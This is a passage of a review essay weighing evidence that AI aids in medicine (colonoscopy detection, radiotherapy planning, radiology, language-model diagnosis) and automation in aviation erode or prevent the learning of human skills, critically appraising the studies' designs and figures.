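The endoscopists in the Polish study had all learned to find polyps long before CADe existed. For trainees, who have not, the concern is never-skilling, meaning that they may never learn to find polyps well on their own. An editorial that Calafiore quotes alongside the American results warned that the software might act as a crutch, causing a gap in skill and hiding it until the software is taken away.

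In the one direct comparison so far, however, endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas more often without it than those who had trained without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six young endoscopists in Kraków, three trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three without. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did independently without AI, the CADe-trained group had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found serrated lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%) and spent longer on withdrawal (nine minutes against eight), though withdrawal time was missing for more than a third of patients. The researchers suggest that having to check so many false alarms had taught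 the trainees to look more carefully.

The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Some doctors are better at finding adenomas than others, and three good ones could have ended up in the CADe group by luck or because of who their mentors were. The confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points treats patients' results as independent of the doctor examining them, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. The study is also retrospective and has no figures on how the trainees performed while they were learning. Still, if CADe seriously prevented people from learning to search, one would not expect this result even from three trainees.

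A randomised trial is now under way at the General University Hospital of Larissa in Greece. FindATrial's *Colonoscopy training with or without artificial intelligence for endoscopy residents* lists the University of Thessaly as the sponsor. According to the registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the trial began in February 2026 and aims to enrol ten trainees with no structured experience of CADe and at least a year of training left. Trainees are randomly assigned to start with or without the software, and the groups later swap. The main results are due in March 2027.

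The trial's main outcome is better suited to the question than the ADR. A supervising expert examines the same patient, and the researchers compare how many adenomas the trainee and the expert found, which largely removes the problem of different patients. (The registration calls this the adenoma miss rate but defines it as the share found, so the actual miss rate would be the remainder.) With only ten trainees, however, one or two unusually gifted people could decide the outcome, as in Kraków. The swap is also a weakness. It works well for a drug that leaves the body, but trainees who spend their first months with CADe keep whatever habits they picked up, good or bad, when they change groups. The cleanest comparison will therefore be the one before the swap, with about five trainees on each side. The registration also doesn't specify whether the CADe group will have the software off when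 the researchers count what they missed. If it is on, the trial will measure how well trainees work with the aid, not what they learned.

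## Have other clinicians lost skill?

Hardly anyone has checked whether clinicians outside colonoscopy have lost skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies of doctors working with AI. Only one, the Polish study of adenoma detection, gave direct evidence about the loss of unaided skill. Sánchez selected studies by judgement and does not claim to have found everything. For example, the Japanese and Norwegian follow-ups are not among the nine studies that the review appraises in detail, but they also concern colonoscopy.

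*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey of what a field has studied), reports that the studies it covered seldom raised deskilling and never evaluated it prospectively. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It also notes that meta-analyses of earlier technologies point against deskilling.

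Researchers have theorised about deskilling much more than they have measured it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises two earlier reviews. In one, Heudel and colleagues attribute deskilling to reduced practice, leaving mental work to a device, and supervising tasks instead of doing them. They distinguish technical, cognitive, moral, social and semiotic forms. In the other, Natali and colleagues describe a broad erosion of expertise, though they allow that clinicians may gain new skills in overseeing software. Sánchez's search produced a figure only for adenoma detection.

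Clinicians worry about losing skill. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, some feared that juniors would "stop practising interpretation" of electrocardiograms, while others thought the software could help teach it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in several countries about the risk, and the British Society of Echocardiography warns of it in a position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*. These opinions don't show whether anyone has lost a skill.

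### A year of radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy planning is the closest clinical case to a true recommending aid, because the software proposes a whole plan. A plan must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing nearby healthy organs. Usually a specialist called a dosimetrist builds the plan, and a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, guides the treatment.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a commercial planning system through its first 12 months of routine use at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The system, which they call by the pseudonym RadPlan, generates an initial dose plan that clinicians review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 hospital administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions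 in which they observed clinicians thinking aloud as they worked.

RadPlan made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better, by the hospital's own measures. But after a few months, clinicians began to voice unease. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often.

The clearest change in behaviour was in a dosimetrist who normally built three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's suggestion. Her plans stayed within acceptable bounds and nobody recorded an error. Other clinicians were more selective, accepting the software's plan in routine cases, and one oncologist ignored it for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases.

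By the ninth month at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. The researchers then ran an informal test during a workshop, asking "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan from scratch without the AI. The dosimetrists finished, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. One participant said, "It's like I've unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart."

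Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong. They report no times for the exercise, no scores for the resulting plans and no baseline from before RadPlan arrived, and they had no comparison group of planners who had never used it. One dosimetrist's remark, "I've gotten slower without it", is also ambiguous. Anyone is slower without a tool that saves time, and the hospital was treating more patients because planning had sped up, so a planner who had lost no skill could still have fallen behind.

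The paper's attributions are also careless. It attributes the remark about unlearned optimisations to a participant with a physicist's code, although the exercise was for dosimetrists, and it quotes a physicist 14 but lists only twelve physicists.

The researchers influenced what they were observing, possibly in both directions. Participants drew comic strips about their changing relationship with the software and later helped design a framework against the erosion of skill, which may have made them more likely to notice lost skill. But when clinicians raised concerns, the team added a display showing who had made earlier decisions on a plan, when and why, to discourage blind acceptance, a protection that planners elsewhere would not have had.

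Even so, the study is good evidence that some planners got less practice at producing alternatives and felt they were losing something. It can't show how much they lost, or whether a few weeks of manual planning would bring it back. A proper test would have been fairly easy. The hospital could have asked each dosimetrist to plan the same few old cases by hand before installation and again a year later, recorded how long they took, and compared the doses to the tumour and healthy organs.

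Some clinicians found their own ways to keep up their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. When another physicist called for manual practice time, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell when staff were working 15% faster.

### Radiologists, pathologists and cardiologists

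Radiology has much larger studies, but researchers have nearly always tested radiologists with the software running, or in a single experiment without it. The largest trial, in Swedish breast screening, randomised 105,934 women. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial measured how the screening programme performed, but not how well radiologists read alone after getting used to AI support.

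The most alarming radiology figures are for errors made while using the aid. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 19.8% and 79.7%. This is a large automation bias, though no product in clinical use is wrong nearly so often. It is not evidence of deskilling, because 50 mammograms are too few for radiologists to lose their skill.

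Papers often blur this distinction. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* points out that wrong AI prompts in radiology and pathology have led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses, which is again automation bias. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the same cardiologists read heart scans with and without AI. After the researchers left out one reader who did not benefit, sensitivity for severe disease was 77.8% without the software and 5.5 percentage points higher with it. The unaided readings were a baseline for judging the software and did not follow months of reliance on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, says there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession. Nobody appears to have tested radiologists, pathologists or cardiologists without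 an AI system after they had used it for months.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The residents scored each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. Each resident scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores on screen from the start. When the residents had a choice, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases.

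The residents made significantly smaller errors in both settings with AI, measured against the consensus of five senior radiologists. They also agreed with one another more. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always shown. But agreement would also rise if all eight residents simply copied the AI.

Savardi and colleagues looked for this in the images on which the AI was wrong. They treated an error of up to two points as acceptable. As the AI's error rose above that, the residents' errors at first grew about as fast. When the AI was wrong by more than three points, the residents followed it less closely, and their own error averaged about 2.8 points. The residents therefore caught the gross mistakes but went along with moderate ones, which are more dangerous in practice because they look plausible.

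The paper calls this resilience to deskilling, but the study tested automation bias. It also doesn't show that the software taught the residents anything, since they did not score another set of X-rays without it afterwards. The residents said they would rather see the AI's score after forming their own.

Studies that tested people after a period of training give better evidence that an aid can teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert in person scored 54, and those who had studied alone scored 38. The study was very small, but the difference between learning with the aid and studying alone was large.

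*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of medical students. Students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays became better at spotting fractures, especially if they had started out weak. Students who trained on only 15 chest X-rays, with less accurate software, did no better than a control group. Students probably need an accurate aid and a lot of practice with it to learn much.

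### Doctors and students with language models

Language models are closer to the radiotherapy case, since they can supply a whole diagnosis with reasons. The best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance.

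Doctors have done better in more recent studies. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians did improve with a customised version of GPT-4. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised crossover study in which 101 American attending physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. Some never opened the AI tools they had been given, and they scored lower than those who used AI. Because the physicians chose whether to open the tools, this difference may partly reflect differences between the physicians themselves.

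All three trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it during the trial, so none measures how months of use affect a doctor's skill. Physicians in the group without AI may already use it every day at work, which is the same weakness the Polish researchers identified in colonoscopy trials.

Trials that give clinicians wrong advice measure their errors while they are using the aid. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The course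 evidently didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped because every participant had taken it.

*El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (2026), a September article in the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica, reports on resident doctors who hand complex tasks to generative AI and become more vulnerable when it fails. The headline uses the word "deskilling" but gives automation bias as the cause, so this article too appears to concern errors made while using the aid.

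Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students to receive misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Tsim and colleagues cite this trial as evidence of mis-skilling, which means learning plausible errors. But the students answered with the explanations in front of them, and the results do not show whether they still believed the errors a week later. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students who had not yet begun their clinical placements gained most from AI where they were weakest, but could not reliably tell when it was misleading them.

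*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study that followed people over time, tracking their use of AI in diagnosis and their critical thinking, but the participants rated their own critical thinking in surveys. Beginners are poor judges of their own skills. Tsim and colleagues cite work in which 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a virtual patient.

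### Why trainees face a different risk

Several of the radiotherapy staff noticed their own decline, or believed they did, because they remembered planning without the software. A trainee who has always had an aid can't notice such a decline. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident who submitted a flawless AI-written note and then struggled to explain its reasoning.

Trainees, who are still learning to work without an aid, also have more reason to rely on one. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised the share of cancers that senior residents detected from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants, who started at 68.5%, gained only two points, which could be due to chance.

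Beginners do need help, however. Greengrass explains that Ke and colleagues, who set out the case for never-skilling in medical education, rely on the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps a learner who lacks a mental framework for a problem becomes useless or distracting once the learner has one. Alone, this effect would favour giving novices more assistance. But learners form the framework by producing answers themselves, so the concern arises when the assistance gives them the finished answer. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, also distinguishes software that delivers a diagnosis from software that asks questions and gives feedback.

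The two risks also do not divide neatly between junior and senior staff. Greengrass points out that a doctor with decades of experience may have little or no framework for a rare presentation. Such a doctor could lose an old skill through disuse while failing to acquire a new one.

A starting score can show whether someone lost a skill or never gained it, but people who have always had the aid have no starting score. If a doctor who has always worked with AI scores badly without it, researchers can't tell from that score alone whether the cause is never-skilling, a slow start or poor teaching. To show never-skilling, they need to compare beginners who trained with the aid to beginners who trained without it, and test both groups unaided.

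According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, those who proposed never-skilling in medicine acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of it from medical training. The nearest clinical comparison, of the six young endoscopists in Kraków, suggests the opposite, since those trained with software found more adenomas on their own than those trained without it.

The evidence for the risk comes from outside medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted AI help improved the students' results during practice, but they did worse than a control group when they later worked without it. Structured AI support largely avoided this harm.

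The same paper cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. On the quiz that followed, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Scientific American. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. People need that skill to supervise software that writes code, so the result is worrying even for someone who never expects to program without assistance.

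These experiments show that an aid can stop people from learning what they would have learned without it. The experiments were short, though, while residents train for years under senior doctors who ask them hard questions, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

Some researchers would nonetheless act now. Ke and colleagues propose that trainees build competence without AI, then learn when to distrust it, and only then use it under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence. A blanket restriction would also exclude software that teaches well, such as the ultrasound program that nearly matched an expert, so it makes more sense to restrict the tools that give trainees the answer.

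In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. A good study of never-skilling needs a group of doctors who learned without these tools, and such doctors will become harder to find.

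## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Airlines went through this change decades before hospitals did. Autopilots, and later computers that navigate and monitor for faults, took over most of the work of flying. Pilots are also easier to test than doctors because they already train in realistic simulators. Researchers can switch off the automation, have dozens of pilots fly the same approach in the same weather, and measure how far each one strays from the ideal path. As in medicine, though, researchers rarely know how well the same people performed before the automation arrived.

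Flying without automation takes manual skill in scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skill, such as knowing where the aircraft is, what has to happen next and whether an instrument reading makes sense. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots are in a different position because they fly constantly, but with a machine doing the work that would exercise these skills.

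### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, about a quarter of them in aircraft without a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. They had therefore learned to fly without one and had manual skills that could decline.

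To test manual skill, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route with different amounts of help. In one setting the autopilot flew. In another the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, while an automatic system managed the engines. In the hardest setting, called raw data, they had neither autopilot nor flight director and worked from the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

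| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach: sideways path | not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Approach: descent path | not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
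| Approach: speed | not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach: altitude | not tested | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Missed approach: altitude | not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The only significant difference between settings was in the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. There, pilots on raw data made six times as many speed errors as those using the flight director. (The article's text reverses the two settings, but its table clearly shows more errors on raw data.) Otherwise the pilots coped, although only two of the 16 ever practised on raw data to maintain their skills. Casner and colleagues concluded that manual skill was rusty but largely intact.

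The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used VOR, an older system of radio beacons that requires retuning the equipment at each stage of the route. None had practised with it recently. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but four of the 16 failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors.

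These pilots still remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next often enough, tasks the computer normally does for them.

The contrast with manual skill is smaller in the raw counts than in the researchers' conclusion. Pilots made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%) and on 34 of 336 hand-flying assignments on raw data (10%), though the two sets of tasks were not matched for difficulty. The navigation errors were more worrying mainly because many happened near the runway. Pilots made errors in 20 of 64 attempts at the four tasks closest to it.

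Next, the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures, then introduced three failures. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but far fewer investigated it properly.

| Failure | Noticed | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
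| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to a stall |

All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, the stall warning went off 4.6 times per pilot on average, and 13 times for one pilot. Fourteen pilots responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added power.

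This part of the study is weaker evidence of deskilling than it looks. The pilots who sometimes practised such failures in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner told Inside Science that the failures were fairly simple and that airlines weren't really teaching pilots how to investigate a problem. If nobody taught the skill well, some of these pilots may never have had it.

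About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. But less able or less conscientious pilots might both let their minds wander and navigate badly, and correlations from one day of testing can't show which explanation is right.

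The study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used the automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots. The copilot was an actor who did as he was told and, unlike a real copilot, did not point out mistakes. Hansman, an outside expert, told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number given the cost of such simulators. Sixteen is still too few to detect modest differences between the settings.

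### Short-haul and long-haul crews

A larger set of experiments in Germany measured manual skill much more finely. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 pilots from one European airline land by hand in a simulator. The airline's rostering department picked the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots are the most likely to volunteer. About half flew short-haul routes in the Airbus A320 and the rest long-haul routes in the larger A340. Both groups included captains and first officers.

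*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes a scenario in which the autopilot and the flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich. The wind was gusty, it was raining lightly, and cloud hid the runway until the aircraft was 270 feet above the ground. The pilots had to follow the instrument landing system, in which one radio beam (the localizer) lines the aircraft up with the runway and another (the glide slope) guides its descent.

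| Group | Landings in past 30 days | Total flying hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

The cockpit display shows deviations from the beams in dots, and a licensing test allows a pilot to stray at most one dot in any direction. The 2018 article gives the average error, combining localizer and glide slope, for subgroups of each fleet. The figures below are averages of those subgroups, weighted by size.

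| Height above ground | Short-haul pilots | Long-haul pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 1,000 feet | 0.12 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 1,000 to 270 feet | 0.15 dots | 0.29 dots |
| 270 to 50 feet | 0.42 dots | 0.65 dots |

Because they made fewer landings, long-haul pilots were about twice as far off the ideal path as short-haul pilots until they could see the runway, and about one and a half times as far off after that. A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of performance, and recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on that type of aircraft or years since flight school. Long-haul captains had more than four times as many flying hours as short-haul first officers, but the extra experience did not make up for the missing landings.

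Near the ground, the long-haul pilots also spent more time moving the control stick sideways and forwards or backwards at once, about three quarters of the time compared with about two thirds for the short-haul pilots. Instructors on these Airbus aircraft advise against this because it tends to be less precise. In most of the article's comparisons, pilots who moved the stick in one direction at a time had somewhat smaller errors, though few of those differences were statistically significant.

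An average error of 0.29 dots is well inside the limit, but an average doesn't show the largest errors. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went beyond the one-dot limit at some point in the approach, enough to fail a licensing test. These counts are small, so the difference between them might be due to chance. However, the captains' largest deviation above the glide slope averaged 0.80 dots, compared with 0.48 for the first officers, and most of the other measures showed a similar gap.

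### How both findings can be true

Casner's team found manual skill mostly intact, and Haslbeck's found it eroded. Much of the disagreement comes from the measuring scale. In the 747 study, researchers recorded an error in following the beams only when the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot who flew 0.29 dots off the path, the long-haul average, would have had no such errors recorded. Both results are consistent with manual skill becoming noticeably less precise with disuse but remaining good enough for most pilots on most approaches. The German experiments did not test navigation or the diagnosis of failures, so they can't show whether manual skill fades faster or slower than cognitive skill.

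The cause of the erosion is harder to establish. The full title of *Flying the Needles* attributes it to flight deck automation, but the study compared pilots who land often with pilots who land seldom, and short-haul pilots use autopilots too. Long-haul pilots get less practice partly because the autopilot flies the long middle of each trip, and partly because a ten-hour trip has only one landing, which two or more pilots have to share, so they would land rarely even without automation.

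The two fleets also flew different aircraft. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and approaches the runway at 154 knots instead of 137. Haslbeck and his co-authors argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, that the licensing limits are the same for both, and that a heavy aircraft might even be steadier in gusts. They accept that aircraft type remains a confound, especially for how pilots moved the stick. Both fleets included captains and first officers, which makes it less likely that long-haul pilots flew worse only because they were older. To separate practice from aircraft type, an airline could give some randomly chosen long-haul pilots extra landings and test everyone again in the same simulator.

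Veillette's 1995 experiment, as summarised by Haslbeck and Kirchner's team, came closer to testing automation itself by comparing airline pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. Those used to automation deviated significantly more from the ideal path when flying by hand. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because pilots are not assigned to aircraft at random.

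Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots a demanding task in a Boeing 737 simulator, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them poor. The amount of hand flying they had done recently influenced their performance more than their long-term hand-flying experience did. This effect was notable for airspeed control, which investigators have cited as a factor in many accidents involving poor manual flying.

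Ebbatson opens with one such accident. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England chose to land by hand in good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued with raw data, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach. The aircraft lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual skill as a significant factor. However, the crew had to recover by hand only because they had not caught their mistake in operating the automation earlier.

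Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline transport licence. The average grades ranged from 3.2 for take-off to under 2.4 for flying a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop aircraft fly while waiting. Although most of the pilots thought their basic skills had declined, none had disagreed beforehand with a statement that they could fly a set of such manoeuvres on raw data, so self-assessment is evidently a poor substitute for a test.

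Gillen also compared 12 pilots of wide-body aircraft, who make few landings, with 18 pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make many, and found no significant difference. This conflicts with the German result, but comparing 30 pilots graded on a five-point scale is much less sensitive than comparing 126 pilots whose deviations a computer recorded. Like most studies in this literature, Gillen's had no earlier scores, so an airline could conclude from poor grades that its pilots need practice, whatever the cause, but not that they were once better.

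Pilots' knowledge of the automation can also fade. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested 24 pilots. A third were current, a third had not flown one of the two aircraft types in the study for 6 to 12 months, and a third had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight management and autopilot systems work appeared to fade more than knowledge of the basic principles of flight. Pilots' ability to gather and combine information and make rough estimates declined more than their ability to plan or predict. Half the pilots had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. The report concerns absence from flying, so its results apply only indirectly to pilots who fly every week with the automation on.

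### Flight planning with a calculator

The aviation experiments that most resemble work with a recommending aid concern planning on the ground. Volz reports them in full in her 2018 master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*. She and her supervisor, Dorneich, published a shorter version in 2020, *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

Volz first interviewed pilots about how they plan a flight. They considered calculation and estimation especially hard for beginners, and she thought these skills were the most likely to fade. The pilots said they let software do the exact calculations but kept a rough figure in their heads so that they would notice an implausible answer. They also thought beginners should learn to do the calculations by hand before using software.

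In the main experiment, 59 students with no flight-planning experience learned to calculate headings, speeds, flight times and fuel. The manual method used the E6-B, a type of slide rule for pilots. The automated method used a tablet program that imitated it, and the experimenters told the students exactly which steps to follow on the screen. Before starting, everyone had to complete a practice test by hand without errors. They returned every second week for nine weeks to answer six questions each time, and 46 finished.

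One group used the slide rule throughout, and a second alternated between the slide rule and the tablet. A third used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three sessions in between. The table shows the share of answers each group got right.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
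| Automation | 78% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 38% |

Every group got worse at doing the task by hand. The automation group lost 40 points and the manual group lost 23. Subtracting one change from the other gives a skilling effect of about −17 points, while Volz's own comparison of the two groups' changes gives −20. The difference in decline was just significant (p=0.045). But the final scores of 38%, 47% and 50% did not differ significantly, so Volz overstates the results when she says they fully supported her hypothesis.

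In the last session, the students in the automation group also took longer with the slide rule, about 10 minutes compared with just under 7 for the manual group, and rated the work as much more demanding. They had been faster and almost always right while they had the tablet.

The manual group lost 20 points in the first fortnight, while it was still practising by hand, and then levelled off. Volz suggests that this was partly because she gave the students no feedback, so they could not correct their mistakes. The automation group did nothing by hand between weeks 1 and 9, so it is unclear whether its extra loss came early or late. The alternating group, which used the slide rule every fourth week, finished close to the manual group. Occasional practice may therefore prevent most of the extra loss, although the groups were too small to establish this.

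The students were beginners who had learned the method in a single training session. A new and shaky skill is much easier to lose in nine weeks than one a professional has used for twenty years. The tablet also did sums that have one right answer, which the students copied. A recommending aid in medicine or intelligence analysis gives its user more to do, because it offers a judgement that could reasonably be disputed.

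### Fewer chances to practise

If recent practice is what matters, the obvious remedy is to fly by hand more often, but some airlines make that difficult. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey that Sunjoo Advani of International Development of Technology presented with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers), and 30% of them admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

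One survey respondent commented that pilots strongly fear straying outside set limits and being flagged by flight data monitoring, software that detects unusual manoeuvres after a flight, so they avoid flying by hand in order not to look like "the bad guys". The article gives no figure for how many pilots feel this way, and the claim comes from managers describing their staff. The effect is still plausible, and it would mean that a system meant to catch poor flying discourages the practice that would improve it. Other respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights, and that less experienced pilots practise it less than experienced ones.

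Advani also described a separate analysis of one airline's flight data, in which 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after switching off the autopilot on the approach, though this did not necessarily lead to bad landings. He added that a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level with the flight controls in their most basic mode. These observations come from a conference talk, without details of how the analysis was done, and are weaker evidence than the simulator studies.

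### From flying to judging

Casner's finding that pilots kept most of their hand skills offers little reassurance about people whose work is judgement. The pilots kept those skills because they had once practised them until they no longer had to think about them. Radiotherapy planners and target developers have hardly any skills of that kind. They mostly gather information, work out what it means and notice when something doesn't fit, which is much closer to what the 747 pilots did badly.

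The comparison with an autopilot is looser, because the user of a recommending aid has to decide whether to accept its answer, and that decision might preserve some skill. Airlines already require something similar of pilots, who are supposed to check the flight management computer's figures with a rough calculation. Casner's correlations fit the idea that pilots who actually do this stay sharper, but they do not show that checking is enough to preserve the ability to produce the answer.

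The alerting system that Casner's team disabled is a closer match to a recommending AI aid. On a 747-400, it detects a failure, names it and, for many failures, recommends what to do. Without it, the pilots could tell that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. A doctor who has come to depend on a diagnostic program might likewise sense that a case is odd but not know where to look.

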